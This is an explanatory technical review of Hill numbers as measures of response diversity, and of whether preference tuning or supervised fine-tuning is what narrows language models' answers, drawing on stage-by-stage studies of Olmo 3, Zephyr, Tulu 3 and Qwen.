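# Hill numbers and the diversity of language model responses: does preference tuning reduce the effective number of distinct answers?

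## How Hill numbers count distinct responses

Hill numbers are a family of diversity measures from ecology. Each one converts the proportions of species in a community into an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would make up an equally diverse community. A wood where nearly every tree is a beech has an effective number barely above 1, even if many other species grow there. Political scientists use one of these measures on parties' shares of seats, and economists have used its reciprocal on firms' shares of a market. More recently, researchers have applied it, or closely related measures, to language models' answers.

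A language model produces text by sampling, so asking it the same question fifty times can produce fifty different answers or the same answer every time. Several studies have found that finished assistants give less varied answers than the base models they are built from. A commonly suspected cause is preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements of which response is better. Testing this requires counting distinct answers before and after tuning, and deciding how much an answer that appeared once in a hundred tries should count relative to one that appeared sixty times. Hill numbers have a parameter that sets this weighting.

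### From a prompt to a number

A researcher fixes a prompt and the sampling settings, then draws n responses, each in a fresh conversation so that no response can influence another. A person, or more often a classifier, groups responses that count as the same answer into types, which correspond to species in ecology. The researcher divides each type's count by n to get its proportion, then calculates the Hill number from the proportions. Ten responses can contain at most ten types, so a small sample understates the diversity of a varied model. Ecologists therefore estimate coverage, the share of total probability that belongs to types already in the sample, before they compare samples.

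The prompt has to stay fixed because variety across prompts is different from variety among responses to the same prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to each of a hundred questions still produces a hundred different texts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) make this point formally in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Two responses are independent given the prompt, but averaging over a shared random prompt does not necessarily preserve that independence. It is therefore safer to compute a value for each prompt and then average the values.

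Write p_i for the proportion of type i. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum runs over the types that occur. The order q can be any number from 0 upwards, and it sets the weight of rare types: the higher the order, the less they matter.

*Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020) explains the formula in terms of rarity, defined as 1/p_i for type i. An answer that makes up a tenth of the responses therefore has a rarity of 10. Diversity is the average rarity of a response picked at random, and the order determines which kind of average to use. Order 0 uses the arithmetic mean, order 1 the geometric mean, and order 2 the harmonic mean.

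The formula is undefined at q = 1 because the exponent divides by zero, but its limit exists. Taking logarithms gives ln D_q = ln(Σ p_i^q)/(1−q). The numerator and denominator are both zero at q = 1, so the limit of the fraction is the ratio of their slopes there, which is −Σ p_i ln p_i. This is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, so the Hill number of order 1 is the exponential of Shannon entropy.

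Suppose a prompt asks for a good pet for a small flat, and of ten responses, six say a cat, two a goldfish, one a hamster and one a canary. The table gives the four orders of Hill number that people use in practice.

| Order | Formula | What it measures | Value for 6, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of types present | richness; every type counts once | 4 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i) | exponential of Shannon entropy; each type counts by its frequency | 2.97 |
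| 2 | 1/Σ p_i² | inverse Simpson concentration; common types dominate | 2.38 |
| infinity | 1/(largest p_i) | Berger–Parker index; only the commonest type counts | 1.67 |

The order-2 figure is 1 divided by the sum of the squared proportions. The squares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, and 1/0.42 is 2.38. The sum, 0.42, is the chance that two responses drawn at random with replacement from the ten name the same pet, so it would take an average of 2.38 such pairs to get a match.

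Richness, the order-2 value and the order-infinity value are all correct counts of the same ten responses, but they weight rare answers differently. The hamster and the canary make up half of the richness but contribute only 0.02 of the 0.42 sum of squared proportions. If both responses had been goldfish instead, richness would have halved to 2, the order-2 value would have fallen to 1.92, and the order-infinity value would not have changed.

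An effective number can also rise without any new type appearing, if the most common type loses some of its share to the others. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports what looks like an example, in an experiment that drew 50 responses for each combination of topic, prompt wording and model. The effective number of ideas was 3.34 under the baseline wording, and 3.97 when the prompt told the model to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. The paper describes the gain as reduced concentration on the most common idea, and explicitly not as more countable ideas. A few words in the prompt can therefore change the figure by nearly a fifth, so comparisons between models have to keep the wording constant.

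### Why the value never rises with the order

In the pet example the values fall from left to right: 4, 2.97, 2.38, 1.67. This always happens. Tung, Chave and Levin (2026), in *Beyond species-area curves*, give a short proof. Rewrite the Hill number as

D_q = 1 / (Σ p_i · p_i^(q−1))^(1/(q−1))

The denominator is now a power mean of the proportions, each weighted by itself, with exponent q−1. A power mean never falls when its exponent rises, because a higher exponent gives more weight to the larger entries. The Hill number is the reciprocal of this mean, so it never rises as q increases. It stays constant only if all the types present are equally common, in which case it equals the number of types at every order.

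Their example compares two communities, each with nine individuals and two species. The individuals are split one to eight in the first community and four to five in the second. Both communities have a richness of 2, but at order 2 the effective number of species is about 1.25 in the first and 1.98 in the second, which is more even.

Plotting the Hill number against q gives a curve called the diversity profile. A steeper drop means the types are less equally common. Leinster gives the example of the great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of individuals are human, so the profile starts at 8 and falls almost immediately to just above 1. A chat model with one stock answer and several very rare alternatives would produce the same shape. Two models' profiles can cross, and then which model is more diverse depends on the order q.

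### Why an effective number and not entropy

Hill numbers come from the ecologist Mark Hill's *Diversity and Evenness* (1973), which showed that the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index belong to one continuum and differ only in how far they take rarer species into account. Jost's opinion piece *Entropy and diversity* (2006) did the most to make the case for using the effective number instead of the older indices. Jost compares a diversity index to the radius of a sphere, which is related to the volume but gives dangerous results if an engineer puts it into an equation in place of the volume. For example, a community of sixteen equally common species is, in any ordinary biological sense, twice as diverse as one of eight, but its Shannon entropy in base 2 is only a third higher (4.0 compared with 3.0).

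Jost's remedy is to convert any of the usual indices into the number of equally common species that would give the same index value. For D equally common species, the Simpson concentration (the sum of squared proportions) is 1/D. Setting 1/D equal to 0.42, the concentration in the pet example, gives D = 2.38 again. Converting the Gini–Simpson index, which is one minus the concentration, gives the same D.

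Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* adapts an example from Jost that shows how badly the raw indices can mislead. A meteorite hits an island of 10,000 equally common species, wipes out 90% of them and leaves the rest untouched. Every Hill number falls by 90%, from 10,000 to 1,000. Shannon entropy falls by only 25%, because the logarithm of 1,000 is three quarters of the logarithm of 10,000. The Simpson index, in its one-minus form, falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, a drop of less than 0.1%. Similarly, if a language model went from 10,000 equally likely answers to 1,000, a paper that measured diversity by entropy would report a loss of only 25%.

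The problem is worse when studies start from different levels of diversity. Leinster calculates that losing one of four equally common species reduces entropy by 21%, while losing 90% of a million equally common species reduces it by only 17%. Percentage changes in entropy can therefore rank two losses in the wrong order, which makes them unsuitable for comparisons across models or prompts, though such comparisons are common.

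This rests on the replication principle. If several islands of equal size have the same species proportions but no species in common, the diversity of the whole group should be the diversity of one island multiplied by the number of islands. Hill numbers of every order satisfy this principle, but Shannon entropy does not.

Leinster, again following Jost, imagines a court case in which diversity is measured by its logarithm. An oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on half of sixteen such islands, each with a diversity of 4. Total diversity would fall by half, from 64 to 32, but the logarithm of 32 is five sixths of the logarithm of 64, or about 83%. Using the logarithm, the company's lawyers can say that 83% of the diversity will survive, and the environmentalists' lawyers can say that the threatened islands hold 83% of it.

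For language models, the principle makes ratios of Hill numbers meaningful. A fall from 8 effective answers to 4 is a loss of half, and so is a fall from 80 to 40. But the number of distinct answers always depends on the rule for deciding which answers are the same. If a stricter judge splits every type into two equally common ones, the Hill number doubles at every order, although the model has not changed.

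### What happens to a model between the two counts

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, more questions, or something else that would plausibly follow on a web page. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Preference tuning often follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning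 with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. RLVR is not preference tuning, because its reward does not depend on anyone's judgement of which response is better.

The order of these stages varies, even within one family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage. Its Think and Instruct lines both run from SFT through DPO to RLVR, on different data. Its RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Checkpoints like these make it possible to count distinct responses immediately before and after preference tuning.

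Most developers release only a base model and a finished assistant, or instruct model, so many papers compare the two. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) pairs base and instruct versions of eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and has them write stories that begin "Once upon a time". The instruct versions' stories vary substantially less in meaning. This pairing usefully holds the architecture and original training data constant. But the difference between the two versions includes everything that happened in post-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT, preference tuning and any other steps.

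*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison. Liu drew ten independent responses to each question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and recorded how often all ten fell into a single cluster of meaning. (On such a question the sample's Hill number is 1 at every order.) This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruct version. For a different model line with intermediate checkpoints, the rate rose from 0.0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Only this second comparison measures the change after preference tuning separately, and its increases are much smaller. Because Qwen was trained differently, these figures cannot show how much of its 27.5-point increase came from each training stage.

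Researchers often use "mode collapse" to mean that a model's responses concentrate on a few types although many others would be acceptable. A model that gives the same answer to "What is 7 times 8?" every time has an effective number of 1, but this is not a fault because the question has only one correct answer. Skobelev and colleagues instead define mode collapse by comparison with a target population, so a model collapses only if its responses coincide more often than that population's do.

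### The relatives that studies report

No study appears to have published a full diversity profile for one model before and after preference tuning. The evidence comes instead from measures related to Hill numbers, of which there are many. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found about 80 diversity measures in language research under more than 100 names, while ecologists were moving towards agreement on Hill numbers.

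The closest published use is probably in *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025). They sampled responses from 27 models on 155 topics, broke the responses into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning and computed the Hill number of order 1. They rejected richness because it leaves out how the claims are distributed, and entropy because its logarithmic scale prevents meaningful comparison. Their figure differs from a count of distinct responses because its unit is the claim, so a single long response can contain many types, and because it pools claims from 200 different prompt templates for each topic. They did not compare training stages.

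Other studies use one of the following.

- Cluster counts are the number of types in a sample, which is its Hill number of order 0. *NoveltyBench* (2025) counts two responses as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.
- Exponential entropy is the order-1 number, though not always of whole responses. The branching factor of Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, is the effective number of next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, and in their tests it was typically two to five times lower in instruct models than in base models.
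- Semantic entropy, the measure in the story experiment above, is the logarithm of the order-1 number over clusters of meaning, and needs converting before anyone quotes a percentage.
- Collision probability is the chance that two independent responses to one prompt are of the same type, and its inverse is the order-2 number. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the target population; a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices.
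- The Vendi Score is an effective number computed from the similarities between individual responses, with no sorting into types. It belongs to a line of work that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) motivates by the fact that Hill numbers take no account of how alike two species are.

### Four views of the cause

Researchers disagree about why assistants repeat themselves and how much it matters. Liu traces the loss of variety to DPO, a form of preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo's Think line lost most of its variety in meaning earlier, at SFT. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of answer choices across 105 models, also found the largest loss at SFT in the three model lines with intermediate stages available, as responses concentrated on answers the base model already favoured. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only outputs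 of adequate quality. It found more distinct ones after preference tuning because there were so many more adequate outputs, even though they repeated one another more often. Skobelev and colleagues think researchers should first establish how much variety a model ought to have. They compared four instruct models with human solutions to programming problems. Before any further training, the models had collision ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one was more varied than the programmers.

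## The view that preference tuning itself narrows responses

Preference tuning rewards a model for responses that people like, and a model gets more reward on average if it gives the best-liked response more often. Some researchers think this largely explains why assistants repeat themselves. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) says of diversity that "current alignment pipelines actively push it down". The mathematical case for this view is strong, because the training objective can concentrate a model's answers even if training works perfectly, but the measurements are more mixed.

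### The distribution that maximises the objective

RLHF does not usually maximise reward alone. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the model as it was before preference tuning. The penalty helps to keep the text coherent. For one prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the tuned model, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises

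Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the reference model, which is zero if the two agree and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the size of the penalty on this divergence.

The best possible π has an exact formula:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel. What remains is β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_opt. The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π_opt. DPO aims at the same optimum.

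Ideal tuning therefore multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. For two responses a and b, Z cancels, so tuning multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Because of the exponential, modest preferences can have large effects. Suppose a model recommends a cat and a goldfish equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the cat. RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn preferences into rewards. In that model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the optimum recommends the cat 58 times as often as the goldfish, and the Hill number of order 2 falls from 2 to 1.03. With β at 1, the split would be 60 to 40, the same as among the raters.

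### How a preference for typical text sharpens the distribution

The cat won because more people liked it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that answers can also win merely by being familiar. They propose that raters favour typical text, and they use the reference model's own log-probability as the measure of typicality, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives high probability to conventional wording. The reward then becomes

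r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, the second term turns into a power of π_ref:

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative shares. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which increases the share of responses that were already common. Requests for jokes and stories are obvious examples, since they have many equally good answers and tuning favors the more typical ones.

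When α equals β, the power is 2. If four equally useful answers have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each square by 0.30 gives new shares of 0.533, 0.300, 0.133 and 0.033.

| Order | Hill number before | Hill number after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.94 | −18% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 2.54 | −24% |
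| infinity | 2.50 | 1.88 | −25% |

Richness does not change, because a positive number raised to any finite power is still positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. The paper's conclusion that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse is true only if mode collapse means that options vanish completely. At a power of 20, the rarest of the four answers would have a share of about one in a trillion, and richness would still be 4. The richness of the full distribution therefore cannot measure this kind of narrowing.

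Sharpening can lower the richness of a sample. Ten responses drawn from the original shares contain 3.51 types on average, and ten drawn from the sharpened shares contain 3.02, because the rarest answer is more often missing. A study that counts clusters in small samples may therefore report a loss of types when sharpening has only made those types rarer.

The example also assumes that each type is a single text. The formula applies to individual texts, but Hill numbers are usually calculated for types that each include many wordings, and this can reverse the result. If the four answers had 16, 9, 4 and 1 equally likely wordings, squaring the probability of every wording would give each answer the same total, and the order-2 value would rise from 3.33 to 4. Real cases are unlikely to balance this exactly, but a bias towards typical wording does not necessarily reduce the number of distinct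 answers.

### Evidence that raters favour typical text

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that raters tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

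This is good evidence that ratings correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence of bias. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model may well give clear text a higher probability. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

The study supports a positive α, but it does not establish how much sharpening to expect in a trained model. The estimate used log-likelihoods per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If "per token" means an average over the response, an α of 0.57 corresponds to only 0.0057 on the full log-probability of a 100-token response. With β at 0.1, the power would then be 1.06, which would hardly change the shares. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give 6.7. The helpfulness ratings may also be on a different scale from the rewards used in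 training.

The proposed remedy is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes instead of one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the average diversity score for jokes was 30.0 with a direct request, 58.8 with a request for five jokes, and 62.5 when the request also asked for probabilities. For poems, the corresponding scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. These scores measure the average dissimilarity between pairs of responses, so they are not effective numbers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse.

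The success of both prompts suggests that tuned models can still produce the answers they rarely give first, as sharpening predicts. It does not show that typicality bias caused the sharpening, because a list request would help just as much if ordinary differences in reward had concentrated the answers.

### Whether the objective is built to collapse

*Verbalized Sampling* attributes the narrowing to the preference data rather than the objective, which is the cause GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identify in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They find that with common settings, the optimum often would not be diverse even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They count it as diverse if every high-reward response has a high probability.

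Their first argument is about small reward gaps. With β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that were equally likely before tuning more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, the same advantage makes it only 2.7 times as likely. The result depends on the reward gap divided by β, so whether the objective causes collapse depends on the settings developers choose.

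If the rewards are exactly equal, two responses keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Training therefore leaves the diversity profile of equally rewarded answers unchanged, when the profile is calculated from each one's share of their combined probability. A correct answer that was rare before training also stays rare relative to a common one, which is a failure by the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues, but it is not narrowing. This case matters most for RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns the same reward. Exact ties are less likely in preference tuning, because a reward model gives continuous scores, so the argument about small reward gaps applies there instead.

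When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, the most likely response depends on β. In one simulation, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the less familiar one a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the less familiar answer would become more likely once β fell below about 0.132, and the switch did occur between 0.15 and 0.10. A weaker penalty can thus move a model away from its most typical answer, although the model may then concentrate on a different one.

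Their remedy changes the reward of every response above a quality threshold. It uses one good response as an anchor, gives the others the anchor's reward, and adds a bonus of β times the amount by which their log-probability is below the anchor's. The bonus is the typicality term with its sign reversed. Setting α to −β makes the power 1 − 1 = 0, and any positive share raised to the power of 0 is 1, so each answer in the four-answer example would have a share of 0.25 and the Hill number would be 4 at every order. They report that the change improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

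An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argues that the same penalty prevents collapse. The two papers are compatible because they make different comparisons. Without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the response or responses with the highest reward. A penalty preserves some of the reference model's variety, and β determines how much. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also traces collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that weak regularisation does not fully explain it.

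A real model may be unable to reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are either valid or invalid. As β shrinks, the ideal distribution approaches the base model restricted to valid answers, with their relative shares intact. If no setting of the model's parameters can produce that distribution, training can only reach an imperfect one, and when β is small, even a slight advantage in validity outweighs any loss of variety. The paper predicts collapse onto a narrow set of reliably valid answers. This prediction is qualitative and concerns RLVR, but it shows that a trained model can narrow among valid answers even when the optimum does not.

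### Early comparisons of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning

A direct test has to compare a preference-tuned model with the SFT model it came from. Kirk, Mediratta and their co-authors presented an influential early test of this kind in 2024, covering summarisation and instruction following. They used three measures of diversity, based on the variety of word sequences, the variety of content, and whether responses contradicted or implied one another. They applied these measures to repeated responses to one input and to responses across different inputs. Only the results for repeated responses to one input match the question about Hill numbers.

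RLHF models were less diverse than SFT models on the summarisation task, on several measures. But Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Instruction following is much closer to what chat assistants do, so the study supports the general claim less strongly than its reputation suggests. Summaries of one text also have less room to differ than answers to an open request, and it is unclear whether that made the effect larger or smaller.

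The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a later, psychology-based study that used language models to simulate populations of people and compared them with human data in two domains. It measured how much the simulated individuals varied internally relative to the variation across the population. Models with preference-based alignment generally had less conceptual diversity than versions with only instruction fine-tuning, and no model was as diverse as people. These are the right stages to compare, but the study measured differences between simulated people, so a loss of diversity there need not mean that the same prompt produces fewer distinct answers.

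### Liu's comparisons by stage

Cluster counts come closer to a Hill number. Liu compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, grouping responses that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. Many more questions produced only one cluster with the instruct model, as described earlier, and the average number of clusters per question fell from 9.26 for the base model to 3.58 for the instruct model, out of a possible ten. Few comparisons of a base and an instruct model show such a large drop. Liu stored both models at the same reduced numerical precision.

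A limit of 40 tokens per response explains some of the gap. When Liu raised the limit to 200 tokens on a subset of 50 questions, the instruct model's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30, and its single-cluster rate fell from 32% to 8%. Part of that increase comes from the grouping rule, under which longer responses tend to overlap less. Some difference between the models remained, since the base model's single-cluster rate was about zero at every length. But the fall from 9.26 clusters to 3.58 was measured on answers cut off at 40 tokens, and it would probably be much smaller for the answers users normally see.

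Qwen's developers have not published the SFT checkpoint, so nobody can tell how much of that fall came from SFT and how much from later training. Liu therefore studied two other model lines with intermediate checkpoints. Zephyr, the source of the stage-by-stage figures given earlier, starts from Mistral 7B and goes through SFT and then DPO. Tulu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

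| Model line | Stage | Mean clusters in ten responses | Single-cluster questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| Zephyr | SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| Zephyr | SFT and DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 | base | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| Tulu 3 | SFT | 9.02 | 0.0% |
| Tulu 3 | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 9.31 | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, based on the single-cluster rate, which is the share of questions for which every response was alike. In Zephyr, this happened for three questions out of 200 after SFT and eight after DPO. But SFT and DPO reduced the average number of clusters by almost the same amount, about 0.65 and 0.62 respectively, and both reductions are statistically clear.

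Tulu 3 is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its average fell at SFT and rose again in the last step, ending close to the base model's level. Only one question in 200 produced a single cluster. Because the last step combines DPO with RLVR, the published figures cannot rule out that DPO narrowed the responses and RLVR widened them again. But apart from the single-cluster question, they provide no evidence that DPO narrowed the Tulu 3 models' responses.

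Zephyr and Tulu 3 both used DPO with β at 0.1, so their results should have been more alike if the objective and β alone determined the outcome. Zephyr used about 60,000 preference pairs from one dataset, while Tulu 3 used a curated mixture from several domains, with a correction for the tendency to prefer longer answers. This fits an explanation based on the data somewhat better than one based on the objective alone. However, the starting models and the RLVR step also differed, so comparing these two model lines can't establish which explanation is correct.

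A proof about the optimum is a poor guide to how much variety a particular model has lost. At this β, the optimum would turn a 60 to 40 preference into a ratio of 58 to 1, but DPO removed only about 7% of Zephyr's clusters. Zephyr had one pass through its preference pairs at a low learning rate, which may have left it far from the optimum. Raters also may not have had consistent preferences among answers to these questions.

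These results support the claim that preference tuning can narrow responses further after SFT, and does with some recipes, but not the stronger claim that it causes most of the difference between base models and assistants. Even Liu calls the evidence that DPO explains Qwen's much larger drop "strong, though not conclusive", and the results from the two staged lines suggest that "strong" is an overstatement. The stage with the greatest loss of diversity also varies between model families, and in Olmo 3's Think line it was SFT.

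### Narrowing at each token

The evidence that preference tuning narrows responses looks stronger at the level of single tokens. Liu measured the entropy of the next-token distribution in the Zephyr line, following each model's most likely continuation at every step. The entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. DPO accounts for about 70% of this fall, compared with about half of the fall in clusters. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* similarly found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs in different ways.

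The branching factor is the same kind of measurement, expressed as an effective number of next tokens. Small changes in it compound over the length of a text, so an average branching factor of 2 over ten tokens corresponds to an effective number of 1,024 texts, while a factor of 1.5 corresponds to 58. But many of those texts may be rewordings of one answer, so even a large fall in their effective number does not establish that a model gives fewer distinct answers.

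Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, extends the earlier work on the branching factor by testing why it falls. The branching factor tends to shrink as a response gets longer, because each word limits what can sensibly follow. To separate this from the effect of training, Yang replaced the first part of a response with random tokens and had the model continue from there. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and aligned models, though one Qwen instruct model behaved differently. Some narrowing within a response is therefore a normal result of generating text one token at a time, so a fair comparison of two models has to use the same position in the response.

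Yang made such a comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At every matched length, including the earliest positions, reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had lower branching factors than aligned models that answered directly. Distillation is a form of SFT that trains one model on another's responses, so the additional narrowing may not have come from preference tuning.

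## The view that the narrowing comes before preference tuning

Developers usually apply SFT before preference tuning. If SFT has already removed most of the variety, preference tuning cannot explain most of the gap between base models and assistants, even if it narrows responses further. One claim in support of this view is that the example responses in SFT cause most of the narrowing. A separate claim is that a base model already strongly favours some answers after pretraining, its original training to predict text, and that later stages merely reveal this. There is good evidence for the claim about SFT, at least for some models. There is less evidence for the claim about pretraining, and even if it is true, preference tuning could still reduce the number of distinct answers.

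### What each stage removed in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of training stages. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three from the Think line, three from Instruct and six from RL-Zero. Each model gave 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions about values. After removing the Think models' reasoning so that only final answers counted, they measured variety in meaning by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, then averaging the distance between all pairs of responses to the same prompt.

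The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT accounts for nearly all of the loss of variety, which ranged from 45% to 80% across tasks. RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning on automatic checks can leave a base model's variety almost intact. But its rewards were largely unrelated to most of these tasks, and a language model judge found its stories no better than the base model's, preferring them about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct models.

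The study also reports Vendi Scores, which, unlike pairwise distance, are effective numbers. The first column below gives their average over all 15 tasks.

| Checkpoint | All tasks | Creative writing | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Think, finished | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
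| Instruct, after DPO | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Instruct, finished | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as seven completely different stories. After Think's supervised fine-tuning, but before the model had seen any preference data, 16 stories were only about as varied as three completely different ones. The wording became more varied over the same training, so a count of distinct phrases would have shown diversity increasing.

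Liu bases the argument that DPO causes the collapse on TruthfulQA. In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for most of the loss on this benchmark, lowering the score from 3.4 to 2.0. In the Think line, SFT had already lowered the score to 1.8 before DPO. Which stage appears responsible for the loss on TruthfulQA therefore depends on which line is studied.

On average, Instruct lost more variety at SFT than at DPO, although Karouzos and colleagues describe its sharpest drop as coming at DPO. Their description is true of six of the 15 tasks, including TruthfulQA. In creative writing, the losses were 49% at SFT and 9% at DPO. However, DPO can only remove variety that is still there when it begins. Instruct had 62% of the base model's variety at that point, so its 23-point loss at DPO was 37% of what remained. Think lost 11% of its remaining variety at DPO.

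### Why Instruct's losses are hard to attribute

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's variety. Training on Instruct's broader data raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%.

Instruct's 38% loss at SFT is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, the second of which made the responses more diverse. DPO then removed almost exactly as much diversity as the second round had restored. This makes Instruct better evidence for the preference-tuning view than it appears from the averages. But the restored diversity may have been unusually easy to remove, and nobody has measured the effect of DPO on an Olmo model trained on Instruct's SFT data directly from the base model.

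### How narrow examples make a narrow model

SFT has no built-in tendency to sharpen a distribution. It minimises the average of −ln π(y) over the example responses, which equals the entropy of the examples plus the KL divergence between their distribution and the model's. The entropy depends only on the data, so the best possible model has a divergence of zero and gives each answer the same share as the examples do. If 60% of the examples recommend a cat and 40% a goldfish, the ideal SFT model recommends them in those proportions. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, ideal RLHF would recommend the cat almost every time.

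Ideally, then, an SFT model is exactly as varied as its data. Think's 2.3 million examples came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If two teacher models each have a Hill number of D on some prompt, an equal mixture of their answers has a Hill number of at most 2D, which it reaches when they have no answers in common. If the teachers tend to give similar answers, the mixture's Hill number would be much closer to D.

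The teacher models had also been through post-training. Instruct's examples came partly from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF. Some of the narrowing attributed to SFT when training stages are compared may therefore have come from a teacher's preference tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues think the two teachers explain Think's steep loss, but they did not vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else fixed. Think's SFT examples also included long reasoning, which Instruct's did not, and Instruct's included calls to software tools. Their conclusion that the composition of the training data determines the collapse is therefore stronger than the comparison supports. They leave direct tests of changes to the data to future work.

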